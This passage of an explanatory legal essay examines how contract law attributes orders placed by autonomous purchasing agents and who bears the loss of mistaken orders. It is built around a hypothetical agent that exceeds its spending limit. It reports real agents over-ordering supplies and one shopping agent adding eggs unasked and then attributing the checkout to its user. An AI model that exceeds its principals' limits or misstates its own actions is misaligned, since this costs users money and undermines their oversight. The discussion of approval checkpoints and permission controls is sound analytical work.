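# How the law treats actions proposed, executed and blocked by autonomous software agents

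## What happens between an agent's proposal and its effect?

A software agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no human review of each step. A company might use one to keep its offices stocked. The program would check the inventory, compare suppliers, write a purchase order, send it and pay the invoice. The law attaches different consequences to these steps. Contract law becomes relevant mainly once an order reaches a seller, payment law once money moves, and computer-access law once the program accesses someone else's website. Tort, criminal and data-protection law have their own starting points, and some can apply before anything leaves the company's systems.

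Firms used computers to make contracts long before AI. In the 1990s the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts common rules for commerce, was already discussing electronic data interchange, in which one firm's computer sends orders directly to another's. Those programs did what somebody had specified in advance. An AI system pursues an objective and works out its actions along the way, as UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. This makes the system's output harder to predict. The Model Law is an optional template that has legal force only where a state enacts it. The commission adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December.

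Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to reorder 100 printer cartridges for at most $5,000, and the agent drafts an order for 1,000 cartridges at $50,000. The company is the user, the party the software acts for. The firm that makes the agent or runs it as a service is the provider, and the seller is the counterparty.

The numbers are invented, but agents do place orders like this. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a small café in Stockholm with an AI agent in charge of nearly everything except making the coffee. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the agent had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee attributed the ordering problems to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once earlier orders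 fell outside that window, the agent had no record of them when it placed new ones.

### From instruction to draft

The sequence begins with an instruction, and much depends on whether the company writes the $5,000 limit in the agent's prompt or sets it as a spending cap in the ordering software. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its documentation that the surrounding software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. A purchasing agent whose limit exists only in its prompt can still produce a $50,000 order, which a working cap in the software would stop.

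*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how a request becomes an internal goal, then a plan, then one or more calls to software tools, and finally a concrete operation with details such as an amount and a recipient. The meaning can change at each step, so the final operation may differ materially from the request. In the cartridge case, this could happen simply because the catalogue sells cartridges in boxes of ten and the agent selects 100 boxes.

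Sometimes nobody can find the cause of an agent's mistake. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy…* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after giving a shopping agent a photograph of his grocery list. The list did not include eggs, and the agent gave no reason for adding them. According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself, which would mean that a human step between the draft and the purchase did not prevent the mistake.

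When the agent finishes planning, it has a proposed action, in this case an order with a seller, a quantity and a price. The order has not yet had any effect outside the company's own systems.

### The check before execution

A fixed rule, a filter or a person may check the agent's draft order before it takes effect. If any of them stops the order, it becomes a blocked action. An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse its draft.

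PegasusAI Studio, a platform on which scientists run large computations on shared machines, shows what such settings look like in practice. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels:

- At "assist", the agent answers questions and suggests changes, and the user applies them.
- At "approve", the agent edits files and runs commands itself. It has to ask before it changes anything outside the user's workflow and data folders, and before it submits any workflow for computation.
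- At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

The platform's default is "approve", and its operators have not moved any class of action to autopilot. The agent can read logs and documentation without permission, but it must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change to its own configuration could loosen its permissions. A purchasing agent with similar settings could compare prices and fill in order forms freely, but it would have to ask before sending an order.

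The reviewer may be a person or another AI model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions. The second model blocks, among other things, actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, so passing a check is not evidence that a person saw the action. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

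Wu and colleagues call the last point at which something can still stop a proposed action the "execution boundary". They caution that the boundary covers only the routes that run through it. If the purchasing agent must submit orders through a controlled form but can also email suppliers, the form's spending cap does not limit orders placed by email. Approval can also become outdated if, for example, the agent changes a draft order from 100 cartridges to 1,000 after a manager approves it. Some engineers propose to prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action.

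The UNCITRAL Model Law's definition of an automated system covers any computer system that can act without a human's "necessary review or intervention". The drafters included the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not take a system outside the definition.

### Two things called a proposal

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "proposal". When Thareja and colleagues write that an agent presents a proposed action, they mean that it presents the action to its own user, who answers yes or no. A yes gives the agent permission to go ahead, but it does not create a contract, because the seller has not heard anything yet.

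In contract law, an offer is a proposal to another party to make a contract on stated terms, made by someone who intends to be bound if that party agrees. Under article 14 of the Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (United Nations, 1980), a proposal addressed to one or more specific persons is an offer if it shows this intention and is sufficiently definite. It is definite enough if it indicates the goods and fixes the quantity and price, or provides a way to determine them. The offer takes effect when it reaches the recipient, and delivery to the recipient's place of business or mailing address is enough.

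The cartridge order names goods, a quantity and a price, but it is only a draft while it sits in the company's purchasing system. It can become an offer once it reaches the seller. Sending an offer is therefore an executed action, meaning one that has taken effect outside the user's systems, even though nobody has shipped or paid for anything yet. Other executed actions, such as a payment or the deletion of a customer's file, take effect without a reply from the other side.

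The seller's catalogue is usually only an invitation to make offers. Article 14 treats any proposal to the world at large this way, unless the person making it clearly indicates otherwise. The buyer's order is then the offer, which the seller can accept or decline.

Acceptance is a statement or other conduct by which the recipient agrees to the offer. Under the convention, silence alone is not acceptance. An acceptance normally takes effect, and forms the contract, when it reaches the party that made the offer. The seller can also accept by shipping the goods if the offer or the parties' past practice allows it. A reply that changes the quantity or the price rejects the offer and makes a new one, so if the seller's system replied that it could supply only 800 cartridges, the company would have to decide whether to accept.

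The United Nations convention covers sales between businesses in different countries and excludes most consumer purchases. It would govern the cartridge order only if the seller were abroad and the sale met the treaty's other conditions. National contract laws mostly use the same two elements, though the details differ.

### Performance and reversal

After acceptance, the parties perform the contract. The seller delivers and the company pays, and a software agent may be involved here too. UNCITRAL also counts modifying a contract, terminating it and using the remedies agreed in it as "performance", so an automated message rejecting a delivery or ending a supply agreement is as much a contractual action as the original order.

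Reversal, meaning any attempt to undo what has happened, gets harder with each stage. A draft can simply be deleted. Under the convention, an offer already on its way can be withdrawn if the withdrawal reaches the seller before the offer or together with it. After that, the company can only revoke the offer, and the revocation must reach the seller before the seller dispatches an acceptance. Revocation is not available if the offer was irrevocable or the seller reasonably relied on its being irrevocable. These rules date from a time of letters and telegrams. Email leaves almost no time for withdrawal, and a seller whose own system accepts orders within seconds leaves very little for revocation. Once a contract exists, the company generally needs the seller's consent or a legal ground to get out of it.

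Even a successful reversal burdens the counterparty. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that its agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change mistaken orders. Willison objects that the suppliers had never agreed to be part of an experiment, and argues that a human operator should stay involved in outbound actions that affect other people. His objection concerns time the supplier has already lost when the cancellation goes through, which is a reason to check an order before the agent sends it.

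### Whose act it is, and who answers for it

Attribution is the legal step of deciding whose act a machine's output is. UNCITRAL describes it as linking the output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself". Under article 7 of the Model Law, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attribution. If they do not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

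Liability is the obligation to bear the legal consequences of an act, for instance by performing a contract, paying damages or accepting a penalty. Attribution usually comes first but does not settle liability. Even if the cartridge order is the company's act, the company may have a defence against the seller or a claim against the provider. The Model Law leaves most of these questions to other rules, including those on authority (the power to bind another person by one's acts) and ratification (the later adoption of an act that lacked authority). However, its optional article 8 gives the company a defence if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

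In PegasusAI Studio, every job an agent submits runs under the user's identity and appears in the audit trail as the user's own. Such a log is good evidence of whose credentials the software used, but a court would still have to decide whose act the submission was in law.

The agent itself cannot be the buyer, because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe obligations in its own name. Statutes give companies this status but have not given it to software, so the agent cannot own the cartridges, owe the $50,000 or pay a judgment. UNCITRAL calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality", and its drafters avoided the words "decision" and "autonomous" in the Model Law so as not to suggest otherwise. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another, so a purchasing program is not an agent in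 that sense, even if its maker calls it one.

Some American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, enacted in 2024, forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The ban also covers land, bodies of water and astronomical objects. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which listed a Tennessee bill as pending in June 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts four states that have passed such bills, including Tennessee, and lists human accountability for harm among the sponsors' motives, along with religious belief and child safety.

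Both articles call the laws premature. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain" and that new research keeps appearing, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that lawmakers cannot resolve the scientific and philosophical question of whether AI is conscious. That debate has little bearing on who is responsible for a cartridge order today, because even without a ban, software would have no legal personhood in Ohio or anywhere else until a legislature or court granted it.

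### Six endings for the cartridge order

The company asked for 100 cartridges at no more than $5,000, and the agent has drafted an order for 1,000 at $50,000. From there the story can go several ways:

- (a) A spending filter in the company's purchasing system blocks the draft, and nothing reaches the seller.
- (b) The agent sends the order, and the company cancels it before the seller accepts.
- (c) The agent sends the order, and the seller's automated system accepts it.
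- (d) The seller accepts, as in (c), but already knew that the company had set a limit of $5,000.
- (e) The seller accepts and delivers, and the company keeps the cartridges and uses them.
- (f) Before the agent sent the order, a manager at the company approved a summary of it that left out the quantity.

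## When does a machine's message bind the person using it?

If a software purchasing agent sends an order and the seller's system confirms it, the two companies may have a contract that nobody at either company has read. Since the late 1990s, many countries have passed statutes that stop a party from escaping such a contract merely because no person reviewed the messages. Many of these statutes also attribute each message to a person rather than to the machine. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages count as an offer and an acceptance.

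### The American statutes

In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). Every state except New York has enacted it. The act applies between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two parties can make a contract through their "electronic agents" even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. The official comment describes it as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Section 14 also covers contracts between an electronic agent and a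 person, such as a customer who clicks a button knowing that the website will then complete the sale. Ohio's version, as reproduced on Trellis, follows the uniform text almost word for word.

One example in the commissioners' comments resembles the cartridge order. When a carmaker's computer receives information within pre-programmed limits, it sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. If one of the supplier's employees reviews the order instead, the act's rules on automated transactions still apply, even though only the carmaker's side is automated.

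An approval checkpoint can therefore change how the act classifies a transaction. A company whose manager reads every order before it goes out has not automated its own side of the transaction. The manager's review does not weaken the contract, because the seller can show that a person agreed to the order.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. According to the official comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. In the comment's example, someone programs a computer to order goods when it receives certain inventory data. If the computer issues a purchase order bearing that person's name, both the order and the signature are attributable to that person. A company could still argue that a hacker sent the order, and the seller might answer with security records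 that trace it to the company's systems. Attribution does not determine the order's legal effect, which depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law.

In 1999 the commissioners assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. But they thought programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. The definition does not exclude a purchasing agent built on a language model. However, their comments only explain the act, and courts do not have to follow them.

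The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) has a similar rule with an express condition. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The subsection does not define when an action is attributable, so courts must look to other law. A seller suing over the cartridge order would therefore also have to show that the order was the company's act.

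In most states, UETA governs this question. The federal statute lets a state that enacts the official text of UETA displace section 101 for purposes of state law. Section 101(h) therefore matters most in states that have not enacted that text, such as New York.

Neither act turns an exchange of messages into an agreement. The commissioners illustrate this with two emails in which one party offers to buy "widgets" and the other accepts. The electronic form doesn't prevent enforcement, but the agreement is unenforceable because neither email states a quantity, which American sales law requires in the written record of most larger sales. An offer to buy 100 widgets for $1,000 would meet that requirement, and so would the cartridge order. *Challenging Electronic Assent*, from the American consumer-law organisation NCLC, points out that the party seeking to enforce an electronic agreement must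 prove that the parties properly formed it under state law. NCLC also cites a court's observation that clicking a button does not feel as solemn as signing a document.

### The United Nations texts

The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) has a comparable rule for trade between businesses in different countries. Under article 12, a contract between two automated message systems, or between such a system and a person, is not invalid or unenforceable merely because no person reviewed each action or the resulting contract. Lambert, in *The U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting*, traces much of the convention to UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, to UETA and to a similar Canadian act. The convention excludes consumer purchases and applies in the states that have joined it. Kern counts 20 such states in *From Code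 to Consent* (2026).

Kern considers it unclear whether the convention's drafters meant to let autonomous systems contract without human review. The drafters foresaw that future systems might act autonomously, "at least in theory". The wording favours including such systems, since it defines an automated message system by the absence of human review each time the system acts and does not mention predictability.

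The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting removes this doubt. Article 1 covers both deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output varies within a range of probabilities. Article 2 applies the law to forming and performing contracts, and leaves in place other rules on how people may design or use automated systems, including consumer, data-protection and AI laws.

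Article 5 bars courts from holding a contract invalid on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed the actions that formed it. The same rule covers single actions, such as an automated notice rejecting an insurance claim. An optional paragraph covers contracts that a machine carries out but did not help form. UNCITRAL made it optional because, in some legal systems, it could suggest that such contracts would otherwise be invalid.

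The words "sole ground" allow other objections. Suppose the company and the seller have agreed that a manager must sign any order above $10,000. Article 5 would not protect a $50,000 order that lacked the signature, because the objection would rest on the parties' agreement. Such an agreement can give an approval checkpoint legal effect against the company's counterparty, which an internal checkpoint would not have by itself.

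Article 7's default rule looks to the person who "uses" the system. UNCITRAL's guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The relevant factors may include:

- who deploys the system
- who controls its operating settings and the action
- who benefits from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' established practices

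On these factors, the cartridge order is attributable to the company because it deployed the agent, set its limits and would receive the goods. Running the software on its own servers does not make the provider the user. The company need not have known about this particular order, and the surprising quantity does not by itself prevent attribution.

An online marketplace's shopping assistant would be a harder case. The shopper starts the purchase, but the marketplace may control how the assistant chooses a seller and may earn a commission on the sale. The guide does not rank the factors. The marketplace could avoid the question with a rule that attributes every order to the account holder, if both buyer and seller have agreed to it.

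If a company hires a purchasing firm and that firm runs the software agent, the order may be the firm's act rather than the company's. Agency law then determines whether the firm has bound the company.

### Who has enacted the Model Law

UNCITRAL's records list no state that has enacted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, and its overview of treaties and model laws dated 1 September 2026 has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026). A state may have enacted it without UNCITRAL knowing, because UNCITRAL updates its enactment records only when it learns of changes. By comparison, UNCITRAL lists legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 model law in 88 states.

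Mauritius comes close to enacting the Model Law. Its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, gazetted on 26 May, provides for the recognition of contracts formed through "automated message systems". The 2005 convention uses that term, while the Model Law refers to "automated systems", so the act does not clearly enact the newer text. A separate Commonwealth template, which Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes, is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

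Companies can adopt similar rules by contract without waiting for a legislature. At its session in June and July 2026, the commission told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other experts on model contract terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026).

Until states adopt common rules, the answer can depend on whose law applies. Kern gives the example of a buyer whose AI system orders parts from abroad. The order may be valid under the buyer's law but not under the seller's. In the European Union, article 10(2) of the Rome I Regulation sometimes lets a party rely on the law of its own country to show that it did not consent.

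### Invitation, offer or acceptance

The rules on automation do not determine which message is the offer. This matters because the party that makes the offer gives the other side the power to conclude the contract.

The classic English case about a machine is *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1970. Francis Thornton took a ticket from the machine at an automatic car park and drove in. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, which excluded the operator's liability for injuries. Thornton was later hurt in an accident there, and the operator relied on those conditions.

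Lord Denning reasoned that the operator makes the offer by presenting the machine as ready to receive customers. The customer accepts by driving up and triggering it, so the words on the ticket it then issues come too late to change the contract. His analysis is influential, but the other two judges found for Thornton on the ground that the operator had not given him adequate notice of the exclusion. Lord Justice Megaw expressly left open exactly when the contract was formed.

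Online shops usually invite offers rather than make them. Article 11 of the Electronic Communications Convention treats a proposal that is generally accessible online as an invitation to make offers, even if the website has an interactive ordering system, unless the proposal clearly shows an intention to be bound. If every product page were an offer, a shop with ten printers in stock could be bound to everyone who clicked "buy". A car park barrier, by contrast, opens only when the operator can provide the service at once. A site that delivers a download immediately after payment is more like the barrier than the printer shop, and a court could well treat its page as an offer.

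In the cartridge case, the agent's order is the offer, and the seller's automated reply may be the acceptance. "Your order is confirmed" probably is an acceptance, while "we have received your order" may mean only that the message arrived. Under section 15 of UETA, an automatic acknowledgement proves receipt but does not by itself prove that the content sent matches the content received. Under American sales law, a seller can normally also accept an order for prompt delivery by shipping the goods.

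### When an offer can still be revoked

In English and American law, a party can generally revoke its offer until the other side accepts. A promise to keep the offer open doesn't change this unless the other side gave something in return for the promise. But under American sales law, a merchant who gives a signed written assurance that an offer will stay open cannot revoke it during the stated time, up to three months.

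A software agent could give such an assurance by accident. The commissioners' comment on section 9 attributes both the order and the signature produced by a purchasing program to the person using it. If the agent added "this order remains open for 30 days" to a signed order, the company might lose its right to cancel during that time.

Under the German Civil Code, an offer binds the sender once it reaches the recipient, unless the sender has excluded this effect. The sender can withdraw it only if the withdrawal arrives before the offer or at the same time. The offer lapses if the recipient does not accept it within the stated period or, if none is stated, within the time the sender could normally expect an answer.

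All these rules depend on when a message arrived. Under UETA, an electronic record is received when it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for such messages, in a form that the system can process and the recipient can retrieve, even if nobody reads it. UETA leaves open what happens if the sender then removes the message from the recipient's mailbox. The commissioners compare this to taking a letter out of someone's letterbox, so a company should not count on an email "recall" function to cancel an order.

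A company can also avoid making an offer by having its agent state in the message that the order binds the company only after a manager confirms it. Such a message does not yet show an intention to be bound, so the manager can still refuse the order after the message has been sent. However, a seller whose system accepts only unconditional orders will probably reject the order.

### The EU order button

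Consumers in the European Union have a protection that the cartridge company lacks. Article 8(2) of the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, which member states have put into national law, requires online traders to ensure that a consumer explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay when placing an order. If the consumer orders through a button, its label must read only "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. If the trader breaks this rule, the contract does not bind the consumer.

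In *Fuhrmann-2*, a 2022 case about a "complete booking" button for hotel rooms, the EU Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, so text elsewhere on the page cannot make up for an unclear label.

The law is unsettled when a software agent presses the button. Suppose a consumer asks an agent to buy a printer, and the agent clicks a correctly labelled button that the consumer never sees. The trader can argue that it labelled the button as the directive requires, and that the click is the consumer's because the agent is the consumer's tool. The consumer can answer that the directive requires the consumer's own acknowledgement, and that a label processed only by a program does not warn anyone.

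The trader's argument is stronger on an ordinary web page, where the trader may have no way to tell a program from a person. It is weaker if the trader has built a direct connection for software agents with no button, since the duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement still applies. The agent's approval screen might satisfy that duty by showing the price and a clearly labelled payment button, but the trader would then depend on a screen that another company designed.

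The European Commission presented a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It targets AI agents, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), but as a proposal it does not change the present rule. Consumers who regret an agent's online purchase can already withdraw from most such contracts within 14 days without giving a reason.

### The objection that nobody intended the terms

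A contract requires both parties to intend to be bound. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows how each step of automation has made this requirement harder to apply. The operator of a parking machine chooses the terms in advance. An airline may not know what price its algorithm is charging at a given moment, but it can be said to intend the price because it programmed the rule that sets it. When an AI agent works out terms from a general goal, there is no such rule setting them.

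Lauren Scholz's "Algorithmic Contracts", in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, objects that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Kis's *Contracts and Electronic Agents* had already argued in 2004 that existing principles did not provide a suitable framework for contracts made by electronic agents. The cartridge order is an even harder case, because nobody at the company chose 1,000 cartridges and the company's instruction ruled them out.

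The usual reply is the objective theory of contract, under which a court asks what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, and private intentions do not matter. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia couple signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell their farm for $50,000. They later insisted it was a joke, but the state's highest court enforced the sale because their words and conduct would have looked serious to a reasonable buyer.

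The cartridge seller is in a similar position. It receives an order in the usual form from the company's account and cannot see the instructions behind it. Scholz's objection is about those instructions, but the objective theory applies to what the company showed the seller. By connecting the agent to an account that can place orders, the company gave the seller good reason to treat those orders as the company's.

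German lawyers reach much the same result. Kern reports that the prevailing opinion there is that AI is the user's tool, and that its statements bind the user if they look binding to the recipient. On this view, putting the system into operation shows a general intention to make contracts through it. The commissioners likewise wrote that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". UNCITRAL considered including similar guidance in the Model Law but left the matter to judges, because legal rules on a party's state of mind vary so much.

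The commentator Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin also cite, would treat switching on an AI program as an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program proposes. This suits a seller's chatbot, which waits for customers. It suits a buyer's agent less well, because a seller that has never heard from the agent has not received an offer. Treating the agent's order as the buyer's offer is simpler.

Scholz proposes treating algorithms as "constructive agents", which would borrow rules from agency law without making software a legal person. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, takes a different view. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, DeMott regards agentic AI as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. Both approaches can bind the company to an ordinary order. They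 are more likely to produce different results when the software exceeds its instructions, because agency law has its own limits on authority.

The objective theory protects only a reasonable counterparty. Gilbert + Tobin describe a customer who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. A reasonable customer would hardly believe that the dealer meant to make that sale. But a seller could reasonably believe that an order for 1,000 printer cartridges was intended, since a large office could plausibly need them.

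### The cancelled order and the accepted order

In ending (b), the agent sends the order and the company cancels it before the seller accepts. Under English and American law, there is no contract if the cancellation reaches the seller in time and the order did not include a binding promise to stay open. If the United Nations sales convention applies, the cancellation must arrive before the seller sends its acceptance. Under German domestic law, the company normally cannot cancel once the order has arrived, so the seller could still accept it.

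The company also has to send the cancellation to the right place. If the seller handles orders through a portal, an email to a salesperson's address may not count as received under UETA, and the seller's system could accept the order in the meantime.

In ending (c), the seller's automated system accepts before any cancellation. If its reply is legally an acceptance, the parties by default have a contract for 1,000 cartridges at $50,000. The order states the goods, quantity and price, and it is attributable to the company because the company's purchasing agent sent it. Nobody at either company needs to have read the messages, and the $5,000 limit does not prevent the contract because the seller did not know about it. The company must pay unless it can rely on its agent's lack of authority or on the law of mistake, including special rules such as section 10 of UETA and, where a state has enacted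 it, article 8 of the Model Law.

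## Who bears the loss when an automated order is a mistake?

In ending (c), the company by default owes $50,000 for cartridges that it mostly did not want. Contract law sometimes lets a party out of a bargain it made by mistake. How easily it does so depends on where the mistake came from:

- A person may make a slip while dealing with a machine, such as a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's order form.
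- A fault in transmission may alter a message, so that the buyer sends an order for 100 and the seller receives one for 1,000.
- A machine may produce a bad order itself, as the company's purchasing agent did.

The special rules lawmakers have written mostly cover mistakes made by people. A company whose software made the mistake must usually rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

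### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when one party sends an electronic record to another. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrates both terms with an example similar to the cartridge order. If a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's computer system turns it into 1,000, a "change" has occurred. If the buyer means to order 100 but types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing, an "error" has occurred.

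Paragraph (1) applies if the parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect such problems. If only one party follows the procedure, that party may avoid the record (deprive it of legal effect), provided the other party would have detected the problem by following the procedure too. The act counts callbacks and acknowledgements as security procedures, so the company and the seller could agree that the seller will call a manager at the company before accepting any order above 500 cartridges. If the seller's system skipped the call, the company could probably avoid the order for 1,000. According to the official comment, paragraph (1) covers machine errors as well as human ones, because the party that skipped the procedure was in the best position to prevent the problem.

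Paragraph (2) protects human beings who deal with someone else's machine. An individual may avoid a record that resulted from the individual's own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that electronic agent did not provide an opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the individual must also meet three conditions:

- The individual promptly tells the other party about the error and says that he or she did not intend to be bound.
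- The individual takes reasonable steps to return whatever he or she received, or to destroy it if the other party says so.
- The individual has not used it or received any benefit or value from it.

The last condition rules out relief for many digital purchases. The commissioners point out that a buyer who sends information back has still benefited from access to it. They would also refuse relief where the goods changed in value before the buyer could return them, because the seller would not get back what it had supplied.

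A seller can keep paragraph (2) from applying by having customers confirm their orders. In the comment's example, the seller's system shows a "confirmation screen" that sets out the order, and the customer must approve it before the order is sent. Alternatively, the system can receive the order and send back a confirmation that the customer must accept before the transaction is complete. Because the act requires only an opportunity to correct the error, a customer who approves the screen without reading it presumably cannot avoid the order under this paragraph.

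Paragraph (3) leaves every other change or error to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Parties can vary paragraph (1) by agreement, but not paragraph (2) or (3). States have enacted these rules with few changes, as in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

### Undoing a purchase by one's own agent

Some writers on AI shopping agents read paragraph (2) much more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that an individual who had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error may avoid a transaction entered into by one of these agents. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, published by Stanford's CodeX centre, give the example of a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They advise the companies behind such bots that a customer can reverse the purchase if the bot offered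 no way to correct the error, and that no disclaimer can take this right away.

The wording of the act does not support this reading. The error must be one "made by the individual", and according to the official comment, paragraph (2) "applies only to errors made by individuals". The customer who asked for one mug did not make an error. The individual must also have made the error while dealing with the electronic agent "of another person", which the comment explains as the other party to the transaction. The commissioners call an error caused by the electronic agent a "system error". Paragraph (1) governs such an error if the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Otherwise, the general law of mistake applies.

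Supporters of the broad reading could reply that the provider runs the shopping bot, so the bot is another person's electronic agent even from the customer's point of view. But the remaining conditions make little sense on that view. The customer has to notify "the other person" who received the order and return the goods to that person, which describes the mug seller, not the bot's provider. The reply works better if a retailer both runs the shopping assistant and sells the mugs, though even then the customer must have made the error.

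The case is harder when a person makes the mistake and a bot passes it on. Suppose a customer mistakenly types "100 mugs" into a shopping bot, which sends that number to a shop whose website offers no chance to correct it. A court might regard the bot as just a way of reaching the shop's system, much like a web browser, but that argument weakens as the bot makes more of the choices itself.

The purpose of paragraph (2) also favours the narrow reading. The commissioners wanted to give businesses that take orders by machine a reason to build in safeguards. The mug seller can add a confirmation page to its own website, but it does not design its customers' shopping bots. If customers could undo their bots' mistaken orders, the seller would bear the loss when someone else's product lacked a safeguard.

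Stern and Greenwood defend the rule as fair, and they are right that a review step before purchase is sensible design. They also acknowledge that the rule's implications are largely untested, and ask whether any purchase by a shopping bot could be final before the customer has had a chance to review it. Courts have reason not to read the rule as delaying every such purchase, because sellers could not safely ship until some unknown period had passed. The rule would not help the cartridge company either way, because it protects only individuals and not companies.

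### Input errors and unexpected actions in the United Nations texts

Article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention is similar to UETA's paragraph (2). It covers an input error that a person makes while dealing with an automated system that offers no opportunity to correct it. The explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention* describes these errors as typically unintentional keystrokes. The mistaken party may withdraw the part of the message containing the error if it notifies the other side as soon as possible and has not gained any material benefit from the goods or services.

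Unlike UETA, the convention deals expressly with employees. A human must have made the error, but the right to withdraw belongs to the party for whom that person was acting. If a clerk at the cartridge company had typed 1,000 into the seller's order form, the company could use article 14. It cannot use the article when its software agent chose the number, because errors made by a computer are excluded.

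UNCITRAL explains why mistakes people make when dealing with an automated system needed their own rule. In some legal systems, a party that wants to avoid the consequences of a mistake must show that the other side knew or ought to have known of it, which is almost impossible if the other side was an automated process. The same difficulty arises when both sides use software, but the convention's drafters did not offer a solution for that case. They thought a user might deserve some relief if its system produced erroneous messages in a way the user could not reasonably have anticipated. But the answer could depend on matters such as how much control the user had over the software, so they decided that a uniform rule would be premature and left the question to national courts.

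Nearly twenty years later, UNCITRAL wrote such a rule into the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 8 is optional even for states that enact the Model Law, because some of those involved considered a special rule unnecessary and feared that it could interfere with national contract law. Its starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. The other party loses the right to rely on an automated action only if two conditions are both met:

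- The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 covers an AI system that worked as designed but produced a surprising result, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a person's keystroke errors, which UNCITRAL leaves to article 14 of the convention. The surprise must also be serious. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if a party that had known of it from the outset would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms.

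The first condition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, not on what it actually expected. A court would consider the type of transaction, the parties' past practice and perhaps the information the company had about the software. As businesses learn more about the errors purchasing agents make, those errors could become harder to call unexpected. If the provider had warned the company that the agent might ignore spending limits written in a prompt, the seller could argue that the company should have expected an oversized order.

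The parties can agree to exclude article 8. The article leaves in place the ordinary law of mistake and other solutions the parties have agreed on, such as a trading platform's rules for reversing erroneous trades.

### The general law of mistake

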